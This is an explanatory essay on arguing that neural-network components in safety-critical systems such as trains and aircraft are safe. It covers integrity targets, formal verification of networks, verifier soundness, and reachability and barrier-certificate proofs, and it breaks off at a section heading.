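# Safety arguments for learned components in safety-critical systems, and what they leave out about information and users

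## What must be shown before a learned component controls a hazard

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as aircraft flight controls, railway signalling, an infusion pump or the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Regulators let such a system into service only after its makers have argued, with evidence, that it is safe enough. The usual argument relies on a specification, written beforehand, of what the system must do. Some of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody specifies what such a formula must do in the detail that the usual argument requires, and this causes most of the difficulty in arguing that these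 systems are safe.

For example, a train might have a camera at the front and a neural network that processes each image. When the network classifies something on the track as a person, the control system applies the brakes. A driver in the cab can also brake. The hazard (a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions) is that the train is heading for somebody and neither the control system nor the driver has commanded braking. The person may still step clear, so the hazard does not always lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), takes this definition from the international standards bodies.

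### How engineers approve conventional software

Engineers start from the hazards and work down to the code. A team asks what would happen if each function deviated, using a standard list of guidewords such as "none", "too much", "too early", "too late" and "other than". For the train, "none" is a missing brake command with a person ahead, and "too late" is a command that comes inside the stopping distance. "Other than" might be full braking on an empty track, which can throw standing passengers to the floor. The team uses these hazards to derive safety functions (actions that reach or keep a safe state), and then the architecture, the code and the tests. It traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so that an assessor can follow any requirement down to the code or find the requirement behind any piece of code.

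How strict these requirements are depends on the risk. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The car, rail and process industries base their own standards on it. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical target that depends on how often the safety function has to act. If the function works continuously or has to act more than once a year, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour: between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ at SIL 1, ten times stricter at each further level, and between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ at SIL 4. If the function rarely acts, like an emergency shutdown valve, the target is the probability that it fails when called on, from at most one in ten at SIL 1 to at most one in ten thousand at SIL 4. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives $10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 114,000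 years, as the lowest rate that anyone can claim for a high-integrity system in continuous or frequent use.

Civil aviation uses the same figure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the permitted probability of a failure condition to the severity of its effects.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, order of magnitude |
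|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries outside the flight crew | $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | $10^{-9}$ or less |

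The average covers the whole operating life of every aeroplane of the type, and "on the order of" allows an applicant a factor of three at the strict end. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. The FAA treats meeting the numbers as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

The one-in-a-billion figure is less exact than it looks. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the world had roughly four accidents per million flying hours in the 1970s. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that was four per ten million hours, and the objective became fewer than one per ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this objective was divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, which gives each $10^{-9}$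 per hour. A different assumed count would have given a different figure.

Targets of this sort suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can estimate. Code does not wear out, but a bug gives the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur, which engineers call a systematic failure. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband and Schäbe of the train maker Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, explains that the standards treat software as having only systematic errors and prescribe development methods meant to reduce them to an acceptable level. The FAA takes the same approach. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the applicant relies on planned reviews and checks of the requirements, design and implementation, which must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe. So nobody measures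 whether a piece of code meets a target of $10^{-9}$. Engineers use the target to choose a development process, and they rely on their judgement that a strict enough process makes dangerous bugs rare enough.

### Why learning breaks this route

A learned component must still meet the target. Braband and Schäbe point out that the SIL follows from the consequences of a wrong output, so the analysis treats the control system as a black box, whether or not it contains a neural network. The camera network on the train therefore gets the same integrity level as a conventional detector would, but showing that it meets that level is a separate problem.

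A requirement such as "brake when there is a person on the track" is clear to a human reader, but a programmer would have to say which arrangements of pixels are a person, including a person in rain, half behind a signal post, or lying down. Nobody knows how to do that. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for using machine learning at all. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, adds that if engineers had a rule that gave the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. A more diligent team could therefore not be expected to supply the missing specification, because its absence is the reason for using a network.

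Conventional specifications also have gaps. The IET gives the example of "a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which sounds complete but doesn't cover a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through. But when conventional software does something surprising, an engineer can trace the behaviour to a requirement and see what is missing from it. It may be hard to tell why a trained network produced a given output, or which case nobody thought of.

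The developers do have thousands of labelled images, and Adelard concludes that these data are, in effect, the specification. If hardly any of the images show people lying down, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading a document. Tracing also fails, because no particular part of the network implements "person lying down". If the developers try to fill the gap by retraining on more images of people lying down, they alter the outputs for every other kind of image, including outputs that were right before, so they have to repeat all their tests.

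The tests also provide weaker evidence than they would for ordinary code. A greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 brightness levels has $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible values, so tests can cover only a sample of them. Sampling works well when a function behaves much the same between tested points, but Adelard warns that a network's output is often a poorly behaved function of its input, with odd exceptions between those points.

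Bensalem and colleagues write down what a failure probability would mean for such a component:

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's output for the input $x$, and $f(x)$ is the correct output. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise, and $O_p(x)$ is the operational profile, the probability that $x$ occurs in real use. The sum is the chance of a wrong output on a random demand, which IEC 61508 limits for functions that rarely act. But nobody has a full specification of $f$, and developers know it only at the points that somebody labelled. Where two people would label the same blurred image differently, some error remains however good the training. The formula also counts every error alike, although failing to brake for a child is worse than braking for a plastic bag. Braband and Schäbe similarly argue that errors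 need to be weighted by importance, and that this is difficult in high-dimensional data.

They nevertheless propose to treat the network's errors as random and count them toward the allowance that the standard makes for random hardware failures. Their example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing a single measurement with a threshold $z$. If the measurements of left-hand objects follow a normal distribution with mean $m_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$, the probability of calling one of them "right" is $1 - \Phi((z - m_L)/\sigma_L)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is a valid failure probability, but it depends on knowing the distribution, which is why Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. No one has a comparable formula for photographs of people on railway tracks.

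Adelard also accepts that it is practical to treat these errors as random, while noting that they are in principle systematic, because the same image always produces the same output. A second copy of the network therefore doesn't protect against a misread image, since both copies will misread it. A second hydraulic pump helps a great deal, because two pumps seldom fail in the same minute by chance.

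IEC 61508 provides little guidance on learned components. It marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above, though Braband and Schäbe interpret this as applying to AI that corrects faults in a control system, not AI that performs the control function. Newer AI standards exist, but as of March 2026 Adelard still found it hard to say what good practice would be for any given development process.

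Another gap is that the established standards deal mainly with hazards caused by malfunctions. Suppose the sun is low, a track worker in a grey coat stands against grey ballast, and the network outputs "clear". The camera and computer work, and the program runs as its developers built it, but the train does not brake. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Bensalem and colleagues trace them to performance limits and to incomplete or improper specifications. These hazards are probably the larger part of the problem for learned components.

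Developers can narrow the problem by declaring an operating domain, the conditions for which the system is fit, such as a particular railway line in daylight, without snow, up to a stated speed. The IET guidance separates the inputs that belong to this domain from three other sets: everything the software can accept, the inputs that arrive when another part has failed (such as a cracked lens), and the inputs an attacker might construct. The domain is easier to define for a railway than for a car in a city, but Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, list the difficulty of defining precise operating domains among the features that set AI apart from older safety-critical technology. If the domain excludes snow, a person or a system must also detect when snow starts and respond.

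### Where to draw the boundary of the argument

A safety argument for the train can cover only the neural network, the network and the moving train, or both of these and the driver. The scope determines which question the argument addresses.

Assessing the component alone means checking whether the network gives an acceptable output for every input, or for a large enough share of inputs, without considering the train's speed or brakes.

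The next boundary encloses the closed loop of the network, the machine and their surroundings. The network's outputs change the machine and surroundings, which supply its next inputs. The test at this boundary is whether the train stays out of the hazardous state. A network error may not lead to that state, and the train can enter it even when the network makes no error. At 20 metres per second and 25 images a second, a network that misses a person in one image and detects them in the next lets the train travel another 0.8 metres, which seldom matters. But a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop from that speed. If the network correctly detects a person at 150 metres, the train still reaches them at 10 metres per second and probably kills them.

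The widest boundary includes the users, who operate or supervise the system or act on its output. A safety argument at this boundary must show that the whole arrangement avoids harm when a person does part of the work, which depends on information flow and user behaviour. Information flow is what information passes between sensors, the learned component, displays and people, when it passes, and in what form. An example is whether a lamp in the cab lights up early enough when fog has made the network unreliable. User behaviour is what people then do. For example, a driver who has cancelled the same lamp for twenty false alarms this week may cancel it again without looking up.

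The FAA treats hardware failures and crew responses separately. Where a design depends on crew action, the applicant has to verify that the system provides the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Pilots and human factors specialists take part in the review, which may need to be confirmed in a simulator or in flight. But the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the indication seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew carries out the corrective action satisfactorily, even when it calculates hardware failure probabilities as low as one in a billion.

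Braband and Schäbe remark that an assistance system normally needs no integrity level if a human can always override it. Labelling the camera network "driver assistance" may therefore remove its integrity target, although the network and the track are unchanged. Adelard is more sceptical about human oversight, arguing that it protects people only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then reach a safe state. If a train needs 200 metres to stop, a driver who starts to doubt the network 150 metres from a hazard can override it but can't stop in time.

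Whatever the boundary, a safety claim can be supported in several ways. A proof shows mathematically that a model of the component or the loop meets a specification for every input or situation in a stated set. Statistical evidence estimates how often failures occur from tests or operation, and holds only as far as the conditions of those tests or that operation resemble real use. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, backed by evidence that may include proofs and statistics. The missing specification affects proof most directly, because proving anything about the camera network requires a property precise enough to compute with, and "recognises people" is too vague for that.

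## Proving properties of the neural network itself

"Recognises people" is too vague to prove, so researchers who verify neural networks choose narrower claims that a computer can check. For the train's camera network, they could take one photograph of a person on the track and try to prove that the network still outputs "person" if each pixel's brightness changes by at most one level. This is far less than an assessor wants to know, but a proof would cover every image in an exactly defined set, which testing can't do.

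Suppose the photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in research. Three colours per pixel make 3,072 brightness values, and each can stay the same or change by one level in either direction. That gives $3^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{1466}$, and a person would see no difference between them. No test campaign could cover a noticeable share of them, but a correct proof covers them all. The probability of a violation inside the set is then zero whatever the operational profile, so nobody has to estimate how often each input occurs.

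Zhou, Chavez and colleagues summarise the case for proof in *Clip-and-Verify* as "Testing isn't enough". They belong to the team behind α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool in the field. Huan Zhang, who leads the team, argues in Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that engineers already both test and verify critical software, and that networks in self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis need the same treatment. After a network is retrained, a computer can repeat the proofs overnight without anyone labelling new images. If a claimed property is false, the tool can often produce an input that violates it.

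### What a verifier computes

The user of a verification tool supplies a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's output. Call the photograph $x^0$ and scale its brightness values to run from 0 to 1. Then $X$ contains every image $x$ with $|x_i - x^0_i| \le 1/255$ for each brightness value $i$, and $Y$ contains the outputs in which "person" scores higher than every other label. Researchers call this property robustness and write $\varepsilon$ for the permitted change, here $1/255$.

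The tool, called a verifier, may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as proven is true. It is complete if it always settles the claim, given enough time. A safety argument depends on soundness because an unsound verifier may certify a dangerous network. Incompleteness is less serious, since it only leaves some claims unsettled.

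Most of the networks that researchers verify have a simple structure. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and passes each result $z$ through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The unit passes $z$ on unchanged if $z$ is positive for every input in $X$, and outputs 0 if $z$ is negative for every input in $X$. Either way, the unit is linear throughout $X$, and linear functions are easy to bound. Units whose $z$ is positive for some inputs in $X$ and negative for others are harder to bound, and enlarging $X$ usually increases their number.

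A tiny network shows how verifiers handle such units. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose the specification is $y \le 3$. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which carries a range for each value forward through the network. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2. The same holds for $x_1 - x_2$ and the second ReLU. Adding the ranges gives $0 \le y \le 4$, which is correct but too loose to prove $y \le 3$. The output $y$ can never reach 4, because the first unit outputs 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the second only when $x_2 = -1$. The bound is loose because the method treats the two ranges separately, even though both units depend on the same $x_2$.

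Branch and bound recovers some of this information by splitting the problem. In the half where $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1, $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 2 and $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 1, so $y \le 3$. In the other half the two limits swap, so again $y \le 3$. Since the halves cover all of $X$, this proves the specification.

The true maximum is 2, because $y$ equals 0, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or $2x_1$, depending on which units are active, and none of these exceeds 2. More splitting brings the bound closer to 2. Cutting the range of $x_2$ into $n$ equal slices gives $y \le 2 + 2/n$, so 200 slices prove $y \le 2.01$. A real verifier splits only the pieces whose bound is still too loose and drops the ones it has already proved.

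Splitting input ranges works when a network has few inputs. Cutting the range of each of five inputs into ten slices makes 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. Halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs makes $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers for image networks need better bounds and a different way to split.

Better bounds come from carrying linear formulas through the network instead of ranges. If a unit's input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

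$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so each unit outputs at most $z/2 + 1$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the proof needs no splitting. α,β-CROWN uses such lines and runs on a graphics processor. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on an undecided unit, and the tool adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, to make the final bound as tight as it can.

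A verifier can tighten the result further by splitting on a unit instead of an input, treating $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$ as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case. In the small network, two such splits give four cases that together prove $y \le 2$ exactly, which interval bounds could not do with any number of slices. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the extra variables that bring these case assumptions into the bounds. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verification is still feasible in practice because good bounds settle many of the units and eliminate large groups of cases at once.

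### ACAS Xu, the standard test

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, designed around a very large table of advisories. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace an early version of the table because networks take up far less memory. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

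The five inputs are the distance $\rho$ and direction $\theta$ to the other aircraft, its heading $\psi$ relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft, $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

These inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can write properties that make sense to a pilot. One is that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards one's own, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with feet, feet per second and radians as units, $X$ is the set of inputs with

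$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad |\theta| \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{own} \ge 980, \quad v_{int} \ge 960$$

and $Y$ is the set of outputs with

$$y_{clear} > \min(y_{weak\,left},\ y_{weak\,right},\ y_{strong\,left},\ y_{strong\,right})$$

At these speeds the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. A turn could hardly separate them in that time. So a proof of the property shows that the network doesn't get an obvious case wrong, but it doesn't show that the aircraft avoid each other. Researchers who later analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion found encounters that end in a collision. The proof also doesn't show whether a remote pilot would follow the advisory.

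Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published this property and nine others in 2017, along with a verifier called Reluplex. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to ReLUs. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and fixes the violations one by one. It splits a unit into cases only when repeated fixes fail. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some didn't finish.

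They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. A test set that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built for checking verifiers illustrates why. He turns logical formulas into small ReLU networks so that a counterexample exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, a problem that computer scientists have long believed to be hard. But this concerns the worst case, and several verifiers solve all 100 of Manino's networks.

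The ACAS Xu problems are no longer hard. In 2025 three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination. MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, has included MathWorks' worked example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* since its R2026a release. The property holds in 139 of the combinations and fails in 47, so the field's benchmark networks fail about a quarter of the checks. An engineer would still have to judge whether each counterexample is dangerous.

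### What verifiers can and cannot settle

The 2025 figures come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, 16 in a regular track and nine in an extended one. A benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran seven tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a time-out earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

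α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 1,430.2, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third with 1,228.4. The winner settled 2,575 of the track's 2,699 instances, 1,493 of them with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. This is 95%, which sounds as if the problem were almost solved. But 1,080 of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and all 124 that the winner left open concern image classifiers.

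The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some benchmarks from both tracks.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
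| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classifying small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Classifying small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

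One network in the competition, part of a model of a small drone, has only 275 parameters, while the largest has 138 million. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every claim about the largest network, but some of those claims allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units decided. Li and Nguyen of George Mason University supplied a benchmark that includes both original networks and versions they had rewritten to make the proofs harder without changing the outputs. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of that benchmark.

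Of the networks in the competition, the vision transformers most resemble current image models, though not closely. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers so that verifiers could handle them, whereas the smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The reduced models label about 60% of images correctly on a ten-category task, and the permitted change is $1/255$. Even so, the best tool left 75 of the 200 claims undecided after 100 seconds each. The designers had excluded images for which a simpler method could prove the claim and images on which an attack succeeded, so the success rate of 125 out of 200 applies only to hard cases. The rate over all images could be quite different.

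Another approach is to train networks so that they are easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how much accuracy this currently sacrifices. For each network, they give its accuracy, which is the share of test images it labels correctly, and its certified accuracy, which is the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network has 83.5% accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy for changes of up to $2/255$. A network trained for changes of up to $8/255$ has 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on these photographs, so the provable networks make several times as many mistakes on unaltered images. For the camera on the train, this would be a bad trade unless small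 disturbances were the main danger. Even for networks trained this way, verification can leave claims undecided. Across six of them, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

The 2026 competition, which finished in July in Lisbon, had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second, ahead of verifiers that research groups have developed for years. Its makers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

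### When a proof is wrong

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a "proven" result means trusting the verifier. Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs, and the competitions show that this is a real problem.

The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose specifications look true but have hidden counterexamples. All 50 instances in the 2025 version are false, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proven, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. The designers say such a report probably indicates a bug. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team designed the test.

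Rounding can also make a proof wrong. Many verifiers treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$, so $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Different processors may add the terms of a long sum in different orders, and the same network then gives slightly different outputs. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another.

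Rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network can affect a proof. Rounding in the verifier's calculations can make a bound slightly too tight, which a tool can prevent by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Researchers call such a tool floating-point sound, and PyRAT's developers claim this for their tool when it runs on an ordinary processor. The deployed network also rounds, perhaps differently from the machine that ran the verifier. An engineer can allow for that by proving a stricter bound than the specification requires, for example $y \le 2.9$ instead of $y \le 3$, as long as the margin is larger than any rounding error on the deployed hardware.

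The competition scores claims right at the boundary, where the verdicts depend on the rules. In 2025 the organisers scored the results twice, checking counterexamples once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. NeuralSAT and CORA earned full points for their 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench under the exact rule, but lost 150 points for each one under the tolerant rule. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, came first on CIFAR-100 under the exact rule with 190 claimed proofs, of which 19 counted as wrong under the tolerant rule. α,β-CROWN claimed 100 proofs and had no wrong answers under either rule. NNV may have reported so many more because one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

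For 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts still depend on the software and hardware that run the network. It would be safer if verifiers wrote out their proofs so that a separate program could check each step. Kaulen and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, a safety argument that relies on a verifier also needs evidence about the verifier itself.

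SobolBox, which came last in 2025, gave the most wrong answers, and its errors support the case for proof. It spreads test points evenly through $X$, searches further around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". On the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 claims and SobolBox found 215. Under the tolerant rule, 403 of SobolBox's answers on this benchmark were wrong. A search guided by the network's internal structure would do much better, but failing to find a violation still wouldn't prove that none exists.

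### Whether small pixel changes matter

The most common objection to this work is that it proves the wrong property. A robustness proof compares the network's output on one image with its output on nearby images, without checking that the output is correct. In the train example, the concern was a track worker in a grey coat against grey ballast under a low sun. That scene isn't a slightly altered copy of a photograph the network already gets right. If the network misses the worker in the original photograph, it may also miss him in every nearby image, and the robustness proof would still hold.

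People who verify networks can reply that robustness is necessary even if it is not sufficient. Camera noise alone may change a pixel by one brightness level, and a network whose answer flips under such a change is hard to trust in rain. The traffic sign benchmark shows that this happens. Its three networks, most of whose parameters can only be +1 or −1, label up to 96% of German signs correctly. The 45 claims cover nine photographs, with five sizes of permitted change for each. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the claims, so at least seven of the nine photographs have a counterexample even at the smallest size. That is useful to an assessor, and ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed it. An assessor learns much less from a successful proof, because it rules out only one cause of error.

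Researchers have also tried to prove robustness to real-world changes. The MetaRoom benchmark covers slight shifts and turns of a robot's camera. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 claims, but the movements are only of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Larger movements change many pixels a lot, which makes $X$ much bigger and leaves many more units undecided.

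A more ambitious method puts a second network, called a generator, in front of the one under study. The generator turns a few numbers into a camera image, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. For a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, the combined network has four inputs, which are the aircraft's position and heading on the taxiway and two numbers that stand for variations in the surroundings. Six of the seven tools settled all 60 claims about the steering output, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. These proofs cover large and meaningful changes in what the camera sees, provided that the generator produces every image the real camera could, which nobody has proved. If a generator never produces an image of a grey coat against grey ballast, the proof doesn't cover that case.

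There is a further difficulty with image networks that I think is more serious than the choice of disturbance. 

Each proof covers the neighbourhood of one labelled photograph, and nearly all the new photographs that the train's camera takes will lie outside every neighbourhood a verifier has checked. A certified accuracy of 66% is therefore a test result. It estimates how often a proof would succeed on images like those in the test set, and it depends on the operational profile just as ordinary accuracy does. Proofs about image networks still rely on a sample of photographs, although the argument for using proof instead of tests was that it covers every input.

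The objection is much weaker for networks with a few meaningful inputs. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Its specifications include requirements that the estimate stay within an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges, and that it move in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. An engineer can judge whether such properties matter, and six of the seven tools settled all 62 instances. For ACAS Xu, too, $X$ can be a whole region of possible encounters and doesn't need a labelled example at its centre. For networks like these, verification already gives evidence that testing can't, but it remains an open question whether correct outputs keep the machine out of danger.

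## Proving that the whole machine stays safe

Researchers who verify closed loops include the machine's motion in their proofs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, argue for this using the collision-avoidance networks, because proving a property of a single output doesn't establish how the aircraft responds or which advisory follows a second later. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue more generally that without a model of the surroundings, a proof can relate inputs only to outputs, while people usually care about outcomes.

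A specification can also be easier to write for the closed loop than for the learned component alone. The requirement that the train never touches a person involves only positions, whereas nobody can define a person in pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even when they can't define correct object detection.

### Reachable states and barriers

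The state of a machine is the set of numbers that determine what it does next, such as its position and speed. An environment model describes how the state $x$ changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, N(x), d)$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $N(x)$ is the network's command, and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind, that may take any value within stated limits. The machine is safe if no combination of permitted starting state and permitted disturbance leads to an unsafe state.

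Suppose a network controls a train's speed on a downhill stretch and aims for 13 metres per second. The state $x$ is the speed, and the slope adds between 0 and 0.2 metres per second squared:

$$\dot{x} = N(x) + d, \qquad 0 \le d \le 0.2$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the network's command be $N(x) = 0.05\,(13 - x)$, so it brakes harder the faster the train goes. The train enters the stretch at 14 to 15 metres per second and might derail at 20.

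Reachability analysis computes every state that the machine can enter and checks that none is unsafe. If the analysis uses one-second steps and the speed starts between 14 and 15, the network's command changes the speed by between −0.10 and −0.05, and a second term adds between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible speed after one step is therefore $14 - 0.10 + 0 = 13.90$, and the highest is $15 - 0.05 + 0.2 = 15.15$. The next step starts from this wider range, and so on.

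This calculation is sound but loose, because it combines the highest speed with the weakest braking, although the network brakes hardest at the highest speed. The train can never exceed 17, because at that speed the braking cancels the steepest slope. But the overestimate grows with each step, and after 22 steps the computed range extends past 20. Reachability tools therefore use formulas that preserve the link between speed and command, much as network verifiers do, and they split the starting range when the result is still too loose.

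A barrier certificate avoids stepping through time. It is a function $B$ that separates the states the machine can reach from the unsafe ones, and it must meet three conditions:

$$B(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every starting state}$$

$$B(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe state}$$

$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, N(x), d) < 0 \quad \text{wherever } B(x) = 0, \text{ for every permitted } d$$

The left side of the last condition is the rate at which $B$ changes as the machine moves. If $B$ always falls at the boundary $B = 0$, the machine can't cross from the negative side to the positive side.

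For the train, $B(x) = x - 18$ works. It is negative for speeds from 14 to 15 and positive from 20 upwards. At 18 the network commands −0.25, so even on the steepest slope the speed changes by $-0.25 + 0.2 = -0.05$ and the train slows down. This proves safety for unlimited time, whereas reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of seconds. It also means we only need to check one claim about the network, $N(18) < -0.2$, to prove the loop safe, and an ordinary network verifier can do that. If the speedometer may be wrong by half a metre per second, the verifier has to prove the claim for every input from 17.5 to 18.5.

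Finding a suitable $B$ is much harder with a dozen state variables. Researchers now often train a second neural network as the certificate. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, that this is attractive because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, so the search can use AI while the checker stays small and trusted.

### The collisions in ACAS Xu

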